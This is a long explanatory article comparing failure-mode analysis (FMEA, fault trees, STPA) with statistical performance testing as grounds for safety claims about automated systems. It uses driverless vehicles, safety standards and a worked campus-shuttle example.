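# Failure-Mode Analysis and Performance-Distribution Analysis as Grounds for Safety Claims about Automated Systems

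## What can a claim that an automated system is safe rest on?

Failure-mode analysis and performance-distribution analysis are two ways to support a claim that an automated system, such as a driverless vehicle or a program that reads medical scans, is safe enough to use. Failure-mode analysis lists the ways the system can fail, traces the effects of each, and shows what prevents or contains it. A typical conclusion is that every known way the system can fail is prevented or contained. Performance-distribution analysis measures outcomes over many uses and bases the claim on their distribution, usually on its average. A typical conclusion is that a driverless vehicle has caused fewer injuries per mile than human drivers do.

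One of these conclusions can be true while the other is false. A vehicle with an excellent injury record may still have a defect that its makers never listed, because the circumstances that expose it are rare. Makers may also work through a long list of defects and still produce a vehicle that injures people more often than human drivers do, either because the list has gaps or because many small remaining risks add up to a large one.

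Both names are descriptive labels, not standard terms. Failure-mode analysis here includes the standard technique called failure mode and effects analysis, as well as techniques that work back from an accident to its possible causes. Performance-distribution analysis covers crash statistics, clinical outcome data and the test scores of trained models.

Car makers tend to base their safety claims on a list of hazards. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), a critique of the industry's safety vocabulary by an engineer and a law professor, they identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, and deem the vehicle safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, does not explicitly require them to estimate the vehicle's net risk. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise, by contrast,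 based their public safety messages mainly on comparisons with human drivers.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Dictionaries tend to define "safe" in an absolute sense, as free of any risk, whereas engineers tend to use it in a relative sense, to mean carrying no more risk than people should tolerate. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues argue in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) that only the relative sense can apply to vehicles in open traffic. Developers cannot foresee every situation there, and a vehicle cautious enough to rule out all harm would not provide the mobility that people want from it.

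Standards differ on what counts as harm. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss", which also covers injury to animals and damage to property and the environment. Even this broader list can omit some harms. Koopman and Widen point to robotaxis that stopped in the way of emergency crews, which can delay a rescue even if the vehicle hits nobody.

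A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Nolte and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle in public traffic, where a collision with a pedestrian is always possible. The possibility stays latent until the vehicle behaves dangerously near a pedestrian, for example by not slowing down. This combination is a hazardous event. If nothing brings the event under control, the pedestrian gets hurt.

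Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the pedestrian case, the probability depends on how often the vehicle behaves dangerously, how much of its time it spends near pedestrians, and how often someone or something prevents the collision at the last moment. An engineer can lower the risk by changing any one of these factors, for example by keeping the vehicle away from crowded streets.

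### Failures, and hazards in which nothing has failed

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, distinguishes faults from failures. A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure, which is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, a corroded connector in a brake circuit is a fault, and if it stops the brake from responding, the result is a failure.

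A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or function can fail to do what its designers require. A brake, for example, can give no force, give force too late, pull to one side, or engage without a command. These failures affect the vehicle differently and call for different protections, so "brake failure" alone is too vague to be useful in an analysis.

A machine can also cause harm when every part works as built. ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262, calls a design limit that causes this kind of hazard a functional insufficiency. The limit may lie in the requirements, if they omit what the vehicle should do in some situation, or in the technology, if a camera's range is too short in fog. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the limit into dangerous behaviour.

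Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, a long bus with a pivot in the middle, and drove into its back half. The robotaxi had detected the back half, but its tracking software discarded it and followed only the front half. The insufficiency was in the tracking logic, and the articulated bus triggered it. EU law covers such events under operational safety, which includes missed detections, fog, low sun, and foreseeable mistakes by passengers and other road users.

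### Where the system works, and how often it meets each situation

A safety claim applies only within a system's operating domain (in the standards, "operational design domain"), the set of conditions in which the system is approved to work, such as places, speeds, weather and users. A person is usually responsible for keeping a conventional machine inside its domain. For example, a pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen note that a driverless vehicle has to do this for itself, by declining trips that would take it outside the domain and reacting acceptably when conditions change without warning.

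The operational profile records how often each situation in the operating domain occurs in real use. Two towns may have the same approved conditions but very different profiles. A vehicle that handles wet roads badly presents little risk in a town where it rains five days a year, but the same design presents a great deal of risk in a town where it rains two hundred days a year.

The profile enters directly into the calculation of risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) sets out a method that divides the operating domain into scenarios, such as a car cutting in ahead or a pedestrian crossing, and adds up their contributions:

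risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure to the scenario × probability of a crash in it × severity of that crash)

Exposure comes from the operational profile, and the crash probability comes from knowledge of the system gained through analysis, simulation or driving. An error in either factor directly affects the total.

### Safety cases and acceptance criteria

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) divides a safety case into a goal, an argument and evidence. The goal might be that a vehicle stops for people in its path. The argument breaks this goal into smaller claims, such as that the vehicle detects people in time and that its brakes respond, until evidence can settle each one. The evidence may come from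 the design, the way the developers worked, or past experience with the system, so a safety case can include both failure-mode analysis and performance-distribution analysis.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation is based on a safety case and an audited safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report its real-world performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

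A safety case must show that a system meets an acceptance criterion, a rule that sets how much risk is tolerable. Railways and other industries use several such criteria, including one that requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, but two dominate the discussion of automated vehicles.

An automated system has a positive risk balance when it causes less harm overall than what it replaces. In its report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving made this a condition of licensing and held that technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out licensing if the balance is positive.

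Absence of unreasonable risk requires each remaining risk to be tolerable by society's standards, regardless of the total risk. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context according to valid moral concepts of society.

Experts disagree about whether meeting one criterion amounts to meeting the other, and the legal texts do not clearly separate the two. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition makes the absence of unreasonable risk a comparison with human driving, which is the other criterion. Anyone who reads that a vehicle is "free of unreasonable risk" therefore has to check which definition the writer used.

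Criteria also differ in scope. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety arguments about automated vehicles, distinguishes global criteria from scenario-based ones. A global criterion limits the overall risk of operation, and checking it requires data from the vehicle's real operating environment. A scenario-based criterion limits the risk in each scenario, and developers must also argue that scenarios they have not yet identified will not violate it.

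Comparative criteria need a numerical baseline. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the example of a system that drives in traffic jams, with an illustrative baseline for manual driving of 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight injuries per billion hours. The framework excludes collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system could not have prevented. Such exclusions are part of the criterion because they change which events count against the system.

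### Specified and learned behaviour

An engineer who designs a lift door can specify that the door must reverse within half a second if anything interrupts the light beam while the door is closing. This specification covers every closing of the door, including those nobody has tried. An inspector can check any output of the controller against it on a test bench and identify errors before the lift carries passengers.

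A specification can be wrong. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which violates traffic law. Because the mistake was a programmed rule, someone could have found it by comparing the rule with the traffic code, without waiting for a crash.

Nobody has written such a rule for recognising a person in a camera image. It would have to define, in terms of the brightness of individual pixels, what a child with an umbrella has in common with a cyclist half behind a van and a man lying on the road. Instead, developers collect images, have annotators mark where the people are, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a program until its answers match the marks as closely as possible. They then test the program on marked images kept out of training and compute a score, such as the share of people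 it found. A learned component is a part whose behaviour developers fit to data in this way instead of writing it out as rules.

They end up with a set of examples and a score. They can still call an answer wrong for any marked image, but for an image outside the collection they have no written rule to check the answer against, only the general intention that the component should find people. The score estimates how often the component misses somebody in images like those in the collection, but it does not show in what circumstances the next miss will happen.

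The established definitions don't fit this situation well. ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour relative to the design intent, and Koopman and Widen observe that the standard rests on an implicit assumption that a system which carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe. The design intent for the lift door specifies timing to the half second, while the intent for the person detector is only to "find people". ISO 21448 allows for gaps in the requirements, but on their reading it still rests on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before release.

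### A driverless campus shuttle

Real vehicles usually combine learned and specified parts, as does this invented example. A driverless shuttle carries passengers around a university campus, its operating domain. Occasionally a person enters its path and it has to stop. A learned detector checks for people ahead. A separate stop function uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It follows a specified rule and commands a stop when any object is too close, whether or not it is a person. Either the detector or the stop function can apply the brakes.

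| Event | Frequency |
|---|---|
| A person enters the shuttle's path | once per 10 operating hours |
| The trained detector misses the person | 1 person in 1,000 |
| The lidar stop function fails | 1 case in 100 |
| The brakes fail | 1 application in 1,000,000 |

Each frequency in the table describes one event taken by itself.

The acceptance criterion is at most one failure to stop per 500,000 operating hours. A failure to stop means that the shuttle does not brake for a person in its path. This is a hazardous event but not necessarily an injury, because the person may still step aside. The criterion is a fixed rate, not one set relative to a human driver's performance.

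## How does failure-mode analysis support a safety claim?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest procedures for listing the ways a system can fail. The US armed forces described it in 1949, NASA's contractors used versions of it in the Apollo programme, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s.

### From a part to its effects

An FMEA starts with the parts of a system and works forward to the consequences. Analysts take one part at a time, write down its function, and list the ways it could fail to perform that function. For each failure mode, they record the cause, the effect and the existing safeguards. They then rank the failure modes to decide which need work first.

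The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines most of these terms. A failure cause is the process or defect that starts the failure, such as corrosion, a design error or a part unsuited to its job. Analysts trace the failure's effects from the part to the assembly around it and then to the whole system. They grade severity by the worst outcome the failure could eventually produce, even if a milder one is more likely. They also identify single failure points, which are items whose failure brings down the whole system because no backup or alternative procedure compensates for it.

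The function of the campus shuttle's brakes is to slow the vehicle when the control system commands it, and at no other time. The worksheet's ratings run from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the fault is hard to find before it does harm. Two rows of the worksheet could look like this.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the shuttle | Worst effect on people | Safeguard | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
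|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No force when commanded | Leak in the hydraulic line | Does not slow down | Shuttle kills a person in its path | Pressure test every morning | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Force without a command | Short circuit in the valve wiring | Stops abruptly | Standing passengers fall and break bones | Grab rails, low top speed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The second row comes from the words "at no other time" in the function's description. Analysts who thought of brakes only as a device for stopping would leave that row out.

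The first row shows that the brakes are a single point of failure, because the detector and the lidar stop function both act through them. The morning test finds a slow leak but not a hose that bursts later in the day. The makers might fit a second hydraulic circuit or accept the risk because such bursts are rare. Either way, a reviewer can see from the worksheet what the makers knew when they decided.

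An FMEA adds little to safety if nobody acts on it. In the foreword to its 1980 standard, the Department of Defense wrote that probably the greatest criticism of the method was its limited use in improving designs. It attributed this mainly to analysts finishing too late and working in isolation from the designers.

### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

For many years, car companies ranked failure modes by a risk priority number, the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. On the shuttle's worksheet, loss of braking scores 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 and unwanted braking scores 6 × 4 × 5 = 120. A team that followed this ranking would work on unwanted braking, which can break bones, before loss of braking, which can kill.

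Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they are ordinal, meaning they rank outcomes without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could label the worst grade 15 instead of 10 without changing the order of any two outcomes. The loss of braking would then score 150 and move to the top of the list, although nothing about the shuttle had changed.

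*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) shows that multiplying the ratings reduces 1,000 possible combinations to only 120 different numbers, with as many as 24 combinations sharing a single number. Under the car industry's criteria, a score of 360 can describe a dangerous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching before production. The same score can describe a flaw in fit and finish that affects just as many vehicles and that engineers have no chance of catching.

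The product also responds unevenly to small changes, a flaw that *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* (2005) lists among several others. One extra point for detection adds 1 to the product if severity and occurrence are both 1, but 100 if they are both 10.

Practitioners had partly worked around the problem. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older automotive method required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. The American car industry's standards association, AIAG (2008), suggested that companies stop using that number as their primary measure of risk. In 2019 a joint handbook from AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the number with a method called Action Priority. Analysts look up each combination of ratings in a table, which assigns it a high, medium or low priority.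 The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, GM, Ford, Volkswagen and BMW are among the companies that accept the handbook. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard.

Action Priority is a better guide to what a team should fix first, but it does not measure risk. The shuttle's makers could resolve every high-priority item on their worksheet without knowing whether the vehicle meets its acceptance criterion. To check that, they need probabilities and a way to combine them.

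### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction from an FMEA. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile.

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. This discouraged NASA from making more such calculations, and it relied on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. In arguing for fault trees, they say that several common, almost harmless events can combine into a disaster, and that such combinations are often a greater threat than a single rare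 mishap. An FMEA tends to miss these combinations because it usually assumes that only one failure is present at a time.

Analysts connect the events in a tree with gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The campus shuttle fails to brake for a person if the brakes fail or if nothing commands them to act. The second case occurs only if the detector misses the person and the lidar stop function fails.

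```
The shuttle does not brake for a person in its path
└─ OR
   ├─ The brakes fail
   └─ AND
      ├─ The detector misses the person
      └─ The lidar stop function fails
```

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* presents these sets as the qualitative result of the analysis, which analysts can find before they have any numbers. The shuttle has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the brake failure and the other containing the detector's miss and the failure of the stop function.

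To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies at an AND gate, provided that the events are independent. At an OR gate the analyst adds, provided that the probabilities are so small that the chance of both events happening together hardly matters. For each encounter with a person, the shuttle's figures give:

- detector misses and stop function fails: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
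- brakes fail: 0.000001
- total: 0.000011, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A person enters the shuttle's path once per 10 operating hours, so the shuttle fails to stop at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in about 909,000 hours. The acceptance criterion allows 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 500,000 hours, so the shuttle meets it with nearly half of the allowance unused.

The makers can also use the tree to decide where further work would help most. The detector and the stop function together account for about 91 percent of the total failure rate. Making the brakes ten times as reliable would lower the rate only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, while a stop function that failed half as often would lower it to 0.6 × 10⁻⁶. Without any stop function, the shuttle would fail to brake for a person about once per 10,000 hours, which is fifty times the permitted rate.

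These results are valid only if the detector and the stop function fail independently. The shuttle's separate frequencies do not show that they do, and multiplying them would be invalid if one circumstance could defeat both safeguards at once.

### Where the lists and the rates come from

Analysts can usually start from failures that are already known. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), an introduction to the joint handbook from the German side, recommends starting each project from a baseline FMEA that contains what the company learned from earlier products. Brake engineers, for example, know that seals harden and hoses burst because workshops have sent them the broken parts.

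Failure rates come from the same experience. Suppose a manufacturer records 20 failures of a valve in 40 million operating hours, which gives an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when λt is small. The valve therefore has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing within 1,000 hours. Engineers also use published collections of such data, including a US military handbook on the reliability of electronic equipment.

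A calculated rate can be far too low if the technology is new or the conditions differ from those in the records. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a newer kind of hazard analysis, mentions lithium-ion batteries used in aircraft. The manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Standards and regulations preserve lessons from accidents that a company may never have had itself. After the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration published rules in 1992 for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The rules require a process hazard analysis and accept fault trees as a method. The US nuclear regulator expanded its research on risk analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island in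 1979 and issued a fault tree handbook in 1981. An engineer who follows such a document benefits from what others learned from accidents, but the benefit shrinks the more the new system differs from the systems that had those accidents.

### Random and systematic failures

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at unpredictable times. Engineers call these failures random. They can use good records to estimate how many of 10,000 identical hoses will burst this year, but they can't predict which ones.

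A systematic failure results from a mistake in a product's specification, design or manufacture. Every copy with the mistake fails whenever conditions expose it. If the programmers of the lidar stop function had confused metres with feet in one calculation, every shuttle would have had the defect from its first day. A second computer running the same program would not have helped.

All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out. The Department of Defense excluded software from its 1980 standard. Later standards cover it but do not treat it as a part with a known failure rate. Developers do not know how many errors remain in a program, and the chance of triggering one depends on the inputs the program receives. Correcting an error also changes the program, so its earlier record no longer fully applies.

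These standards instead assign levels of rigour, which rise with the harm a failure could cause. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. The levels do set numerical targets for random hardware failures. A safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours at level 1, and less than once per 100 million hours at level 4. For software, the level determines which design, review and testing methods the developers should use, and they have to justify leaving out any that the standard most strongly recommends.

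ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has safety integrity levels from A to D. Engineers determine the level from how severe the harm could be, how much time the vehicle spends in the relevant situation, and how well the driver or others can keep control. The last factor loses much of its meaning when there is no driver.

Civil aviation works in a similar way. ARP4761A, the 2023 edition of the industry's guide to safety assessment, covers how to analyze failures and assign development assurance levels. The levels range from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. DO-178C, the corresponding software standard, then sets tasks for each level. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Under DO-178C,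 a software level does not imply a failure rate.

The shuttle's fault tree does not show this difference. A figure of 1 in 100 makes sense for the parts of the stop function that wear, such as the lidar's motor and connectors. But if the software contains an error, the function fails every time the relevant conditions arise. The makers can argue that careful work has probably removed such errors, and others can use an integrity level to check how careful they were, but an integrity level does not provide a probability to put in the tree. The detector fits into the tree even less well, because its behaviour is learned.

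### Does removing old failures make a machine safer?

With a good record of past failures, it is also easy to conclude too quickly that a new machine is safer because it cannot fail in the ways the old one did. Driver error is the final failure in the chain of events behind 94 percent of crashes, and people have often argued that driverless cars should therefore prevent most of them.

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, tested this reasoning on US crash data. They worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They sorted the driver-related factors in each crash into five categories:

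- sensing and perceiving, such as not noticing a hazard
- predicting, such as misjudging what another driver will do
- planning and deciding, such as speeding
- execution, such as steering too hard in an emergency
- incapacitation, for example by alcohol or sleep

They then assumed that automated cars would perceive better than people and would never be drunk or asleep, but would otherwise make the same errors. Such cars would prevent crashes in which the driver was incapacitated or faulty perception was the only driver-related factor. Perception alone accounted for 23 percent of crashes and incapacitation for 10 percent, so the cars would prevent 33 percent of crashes and the other 67 percent could remain.

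The remaining crashes made up 67 percent of all crashes. They included crashes with planning and deciding factors (41 percent of all crashes), execution factors (23 percent) and prediction factors (17 percent). These shares add up to more than 67 percent because one crash can have several factors. Speeding was a factor in 23 percent of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15 percent, so many of the remaining crashes involved deliberate choices by drivers.

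The 94 percent figure is also weaker than it looks because it refers only to the last failure in a chain. In *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, Mueller (2022) describes a Toyota that skidded on a wet downhill curve and hit a utility pole. Investigators recorded the rear tyres, which had no tread left, as the immediate reason and listed excessive speed and standing water as associated factors. Either better tyres or a lower speed might have prevented the crash.

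The sample consists of 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million, and it excludes crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. Drunk and exhausted drivers are more common in those hours, so the true share of crashes with an incapacitated driver was probably above 10 percent.

The study's finding that driverless cars would leave two-thirds of crashes in place holds only if designers program the cars to take the same risks as people. A car that keeps to the speed limit already departs from that assumption. Even the one-third reduction would require perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction, as IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledged. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its data describe human drivers two decades ago and robotaxis have since built up crash records of their own.

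Its objection to the shortcut still holds and can be extended, because the researchers left out any failures that automation might add. For example, one robotaxi drove into the back half of an articulated bus, a mistake that an attentive person would be unlikely to make. Such a mistake can't be predicted from a list of human errors, so a safety claim about an automated system needs a failure analysis of that system.

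### Accidents in which no part breaks

Some accidents happen without any part breaking, so even a complete list of broken parts would omit them. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long criticised FMEA and fault trees for this reason, and the STPA handbook she wrote with Thomas describes several cases. One is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected contact with the ground, but unfolding the legs in flight produced a false contact signal. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The most likely explanation for the loss is that the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and engines worked, and the software met its requirements.

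A more ordinary example comes from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When a ferry sailed, the rental cars on board moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The cars then blocked the ferries until tow trucks dragged them away.

Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to the practice of dividing a system into parts, analysing each one separately and combining the results. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and influence each other only in direct and known ways. Calculating a probability also requires the failures to be random, which software errors and human decisions are not. Leveson and Thomas accept that these conditions held well enough for older electromechanical equipment, but argue that software now connects parts in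 so many ways that the conditions often no longer hold.

A careful FMEA worksheet could have listed "shuts down the engines in flight" as a failure mode of the landing software, just as unwanted braking is a failure mode of the shuttle's brakes. But that entry might not have revealed the cause. Analysts would look for a broken sensor or a programming error, and they could rule out both without discovering that a healthy sensor gives a false signal when the lander's legs unfold.

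Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. The method has four steps, illustrated here with aircraft wheel brakes, the example the handbook uses for the early steps.

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is an aircraft that comes too close to other objects on the ground. They turn each hazard into a constraint, for example that the aircraft must slow down within a set time after landing.
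2. **Model the control structure.** They draw a diagram of the commands and feedback in the system. The pilots command a brake control unit, and the unit commands the brakes. Switches that respond to weight on the wheels inform the unit that the aircraft has landed.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** They take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to mistime it, or to end it too early or too late. Withholding the brakes after touchdown is unsafe, and so is applying them late in a take-off run.
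4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They look for reasons why an unsafe command could occur, or why the system might not carry out a safe one. After a very soft landing, for instance, the weight switches may not respond, and the unit then has no signal that the aircraft is on the ground.

Something similar happened in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind and its weight switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, analyses a lander's false touchdown signal in the same form. The unsafe command is to disable the thrusters in the air, and the scenario that leads to it is feedback that wrongly indicates a landing.

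According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and the evidence they cite consists of presentations at STPA workshops, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The method also still depends on which scenarios its users think of. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

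For the campus shuttle, the third step would raise the possibility of a brake command that ends too early. The shuttle might start to brake for a person who then trips and falls below the lidar's beam. If the detector does not recognise someone lying on the road, the shuttle moves off again. The fault tree has no branch for this, because its top event is a shuttle that never brakes. STPA can add the scenario to the list but does not supply a probability, so the makers would have to measure how often it happens.

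## How much testing does a claim based on measured performance need?

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to run it and count the failures. Inferring a future failure rate from this count takes only a few lines of mathematics, but for rare and serious harm it requires more hours of use than most developers can collect before release.

### From a count to a rate

Suppose the makers of the campus shuttle run a long pilot. The trips have to match the operational profile, including its share of rain and darkness. The makers estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures to stop by the operating hours. They calculate an interval around this estimate, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, and compare it with the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the criterion were relative to human drivers, they would compare the interval with the drivers'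 record instead.

Four failures in one million hours give an estimated failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twice the permitted rate. But the 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 10.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the makers can't tell whether the shuttle meets its criterion. Forty failures in ten million hours give the same estimate with an interval from 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, and in that case the shuttle clearly fails the criterion.

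The relative width of the interval depends on the number of failures. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a failure rate to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, requires observing (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. A safer vehicle takes longer to produce 96 failures, so its rate is harder to measure.

### What the calculation takes for granted

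A measured rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Test scores of learned components have the same weakness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* (2021), seek to estimate the probability of misclassification per input, with each input weighted by how likely it is to occur in use (the operational profile). An ordinary accuracy score estimates this probability only if the test images represent the operational profile, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues say is rare.

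The system also has to stay the same throughout the test. If the makers change the shuttle's software halfway, they have two short tests of different products.

The usual formulas assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, but real failures tend to cluster. If five people cross in the same thick fog, the detector may miss all five for the same reason, so the misses shouldn't be counted as five independent failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by modelling two unknowns, the failure probability and the probability that the program fails again immediately after a failure.

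Finally, someone has to record every failure. If the shuttle fails to stop but the person steps aside, the failure may go unnoticed unless the makers review the recordings, and each failure they miss makes the shuttle look safer than it is. Gaps in the records of human driving make human drivers look safer than they are, and an automated vehicle look worse by comparison. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that US figures understate injuries by 25 percent and crashes by 60 percent.

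### How long without a failure is long enough?

The shortest test that can support a claim is one in which nothing goes wrong. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of having none in t hours is e^(−λt). The makers can set λ to the permitted rate and choose t so that a shuttle exactly at this rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through without a failure:

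e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3/λ

If the shuttle completes the test without a failure, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below λ. For 99 percent confidence, they need about 4.6/λ failure-free hours.

With a permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 3/λ is 1.5 million hours. Fifty shuttles running 12 hours a day log 219,000 hours a year, so the test takes about seven years, or longer if the makers want to allow for some failures.

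| Failures allowed in the test | Hours needed for 95 percent confidence | Years for 50 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 6.8 |
| 1 | 2.4 million | 10.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 million | 14.4 |

The makers have to choose a row in advance. If they extended the test every time the shuttle failed, a bad design would get several chances to pass.

A design that meets the criterion can easily fail the shortest test. The shuttle's failure rate, as calculated from the fault tree, was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, well within the criterion. At this rate, the fleet would average 1.65 failures in 1.5 million hours and have only a 19 percent chance of passing the test by having none. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the permitted rate.

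The makers might save time by staging encounters instead of waiting for them to occur. The 1.5 million hours contain only 150,000 encounters with a person in the shuttle's path. The makers could stage that many in 2,500 hours by using dummies on a closed track, at one encounter a minute. But the staged encounters would have to resemble real ones in their mix of people, movements, light and weather.

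Simulation is faster still and raises a similar doubt. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit is then whether the test equipment and the program that decides which answers are correct can be trusted completely.

### Targets that no test can reach

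Aviation requires much lower failure rates. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this rate would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of operation for a single unit.

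In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this problem. They took a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, and calculated the average wait for a single failure in testing. The wait would be 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, with one unit, and 114 years with ten thousand units running in parallel.

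Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that developers find and fix, in the hope that a steep enough fall in the failure rate can replace part of the test. They fitted such a trend to data on six programs. To reach the required rate, the developers would have had to find one last bug, which alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

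Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on how often separately written programs fail together. If three teams write programs for the same task and the computer takes a majority vote, two of the programs have to fail together to cause harm. If each program fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, that would happen only about three times in 10¹² executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program through a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

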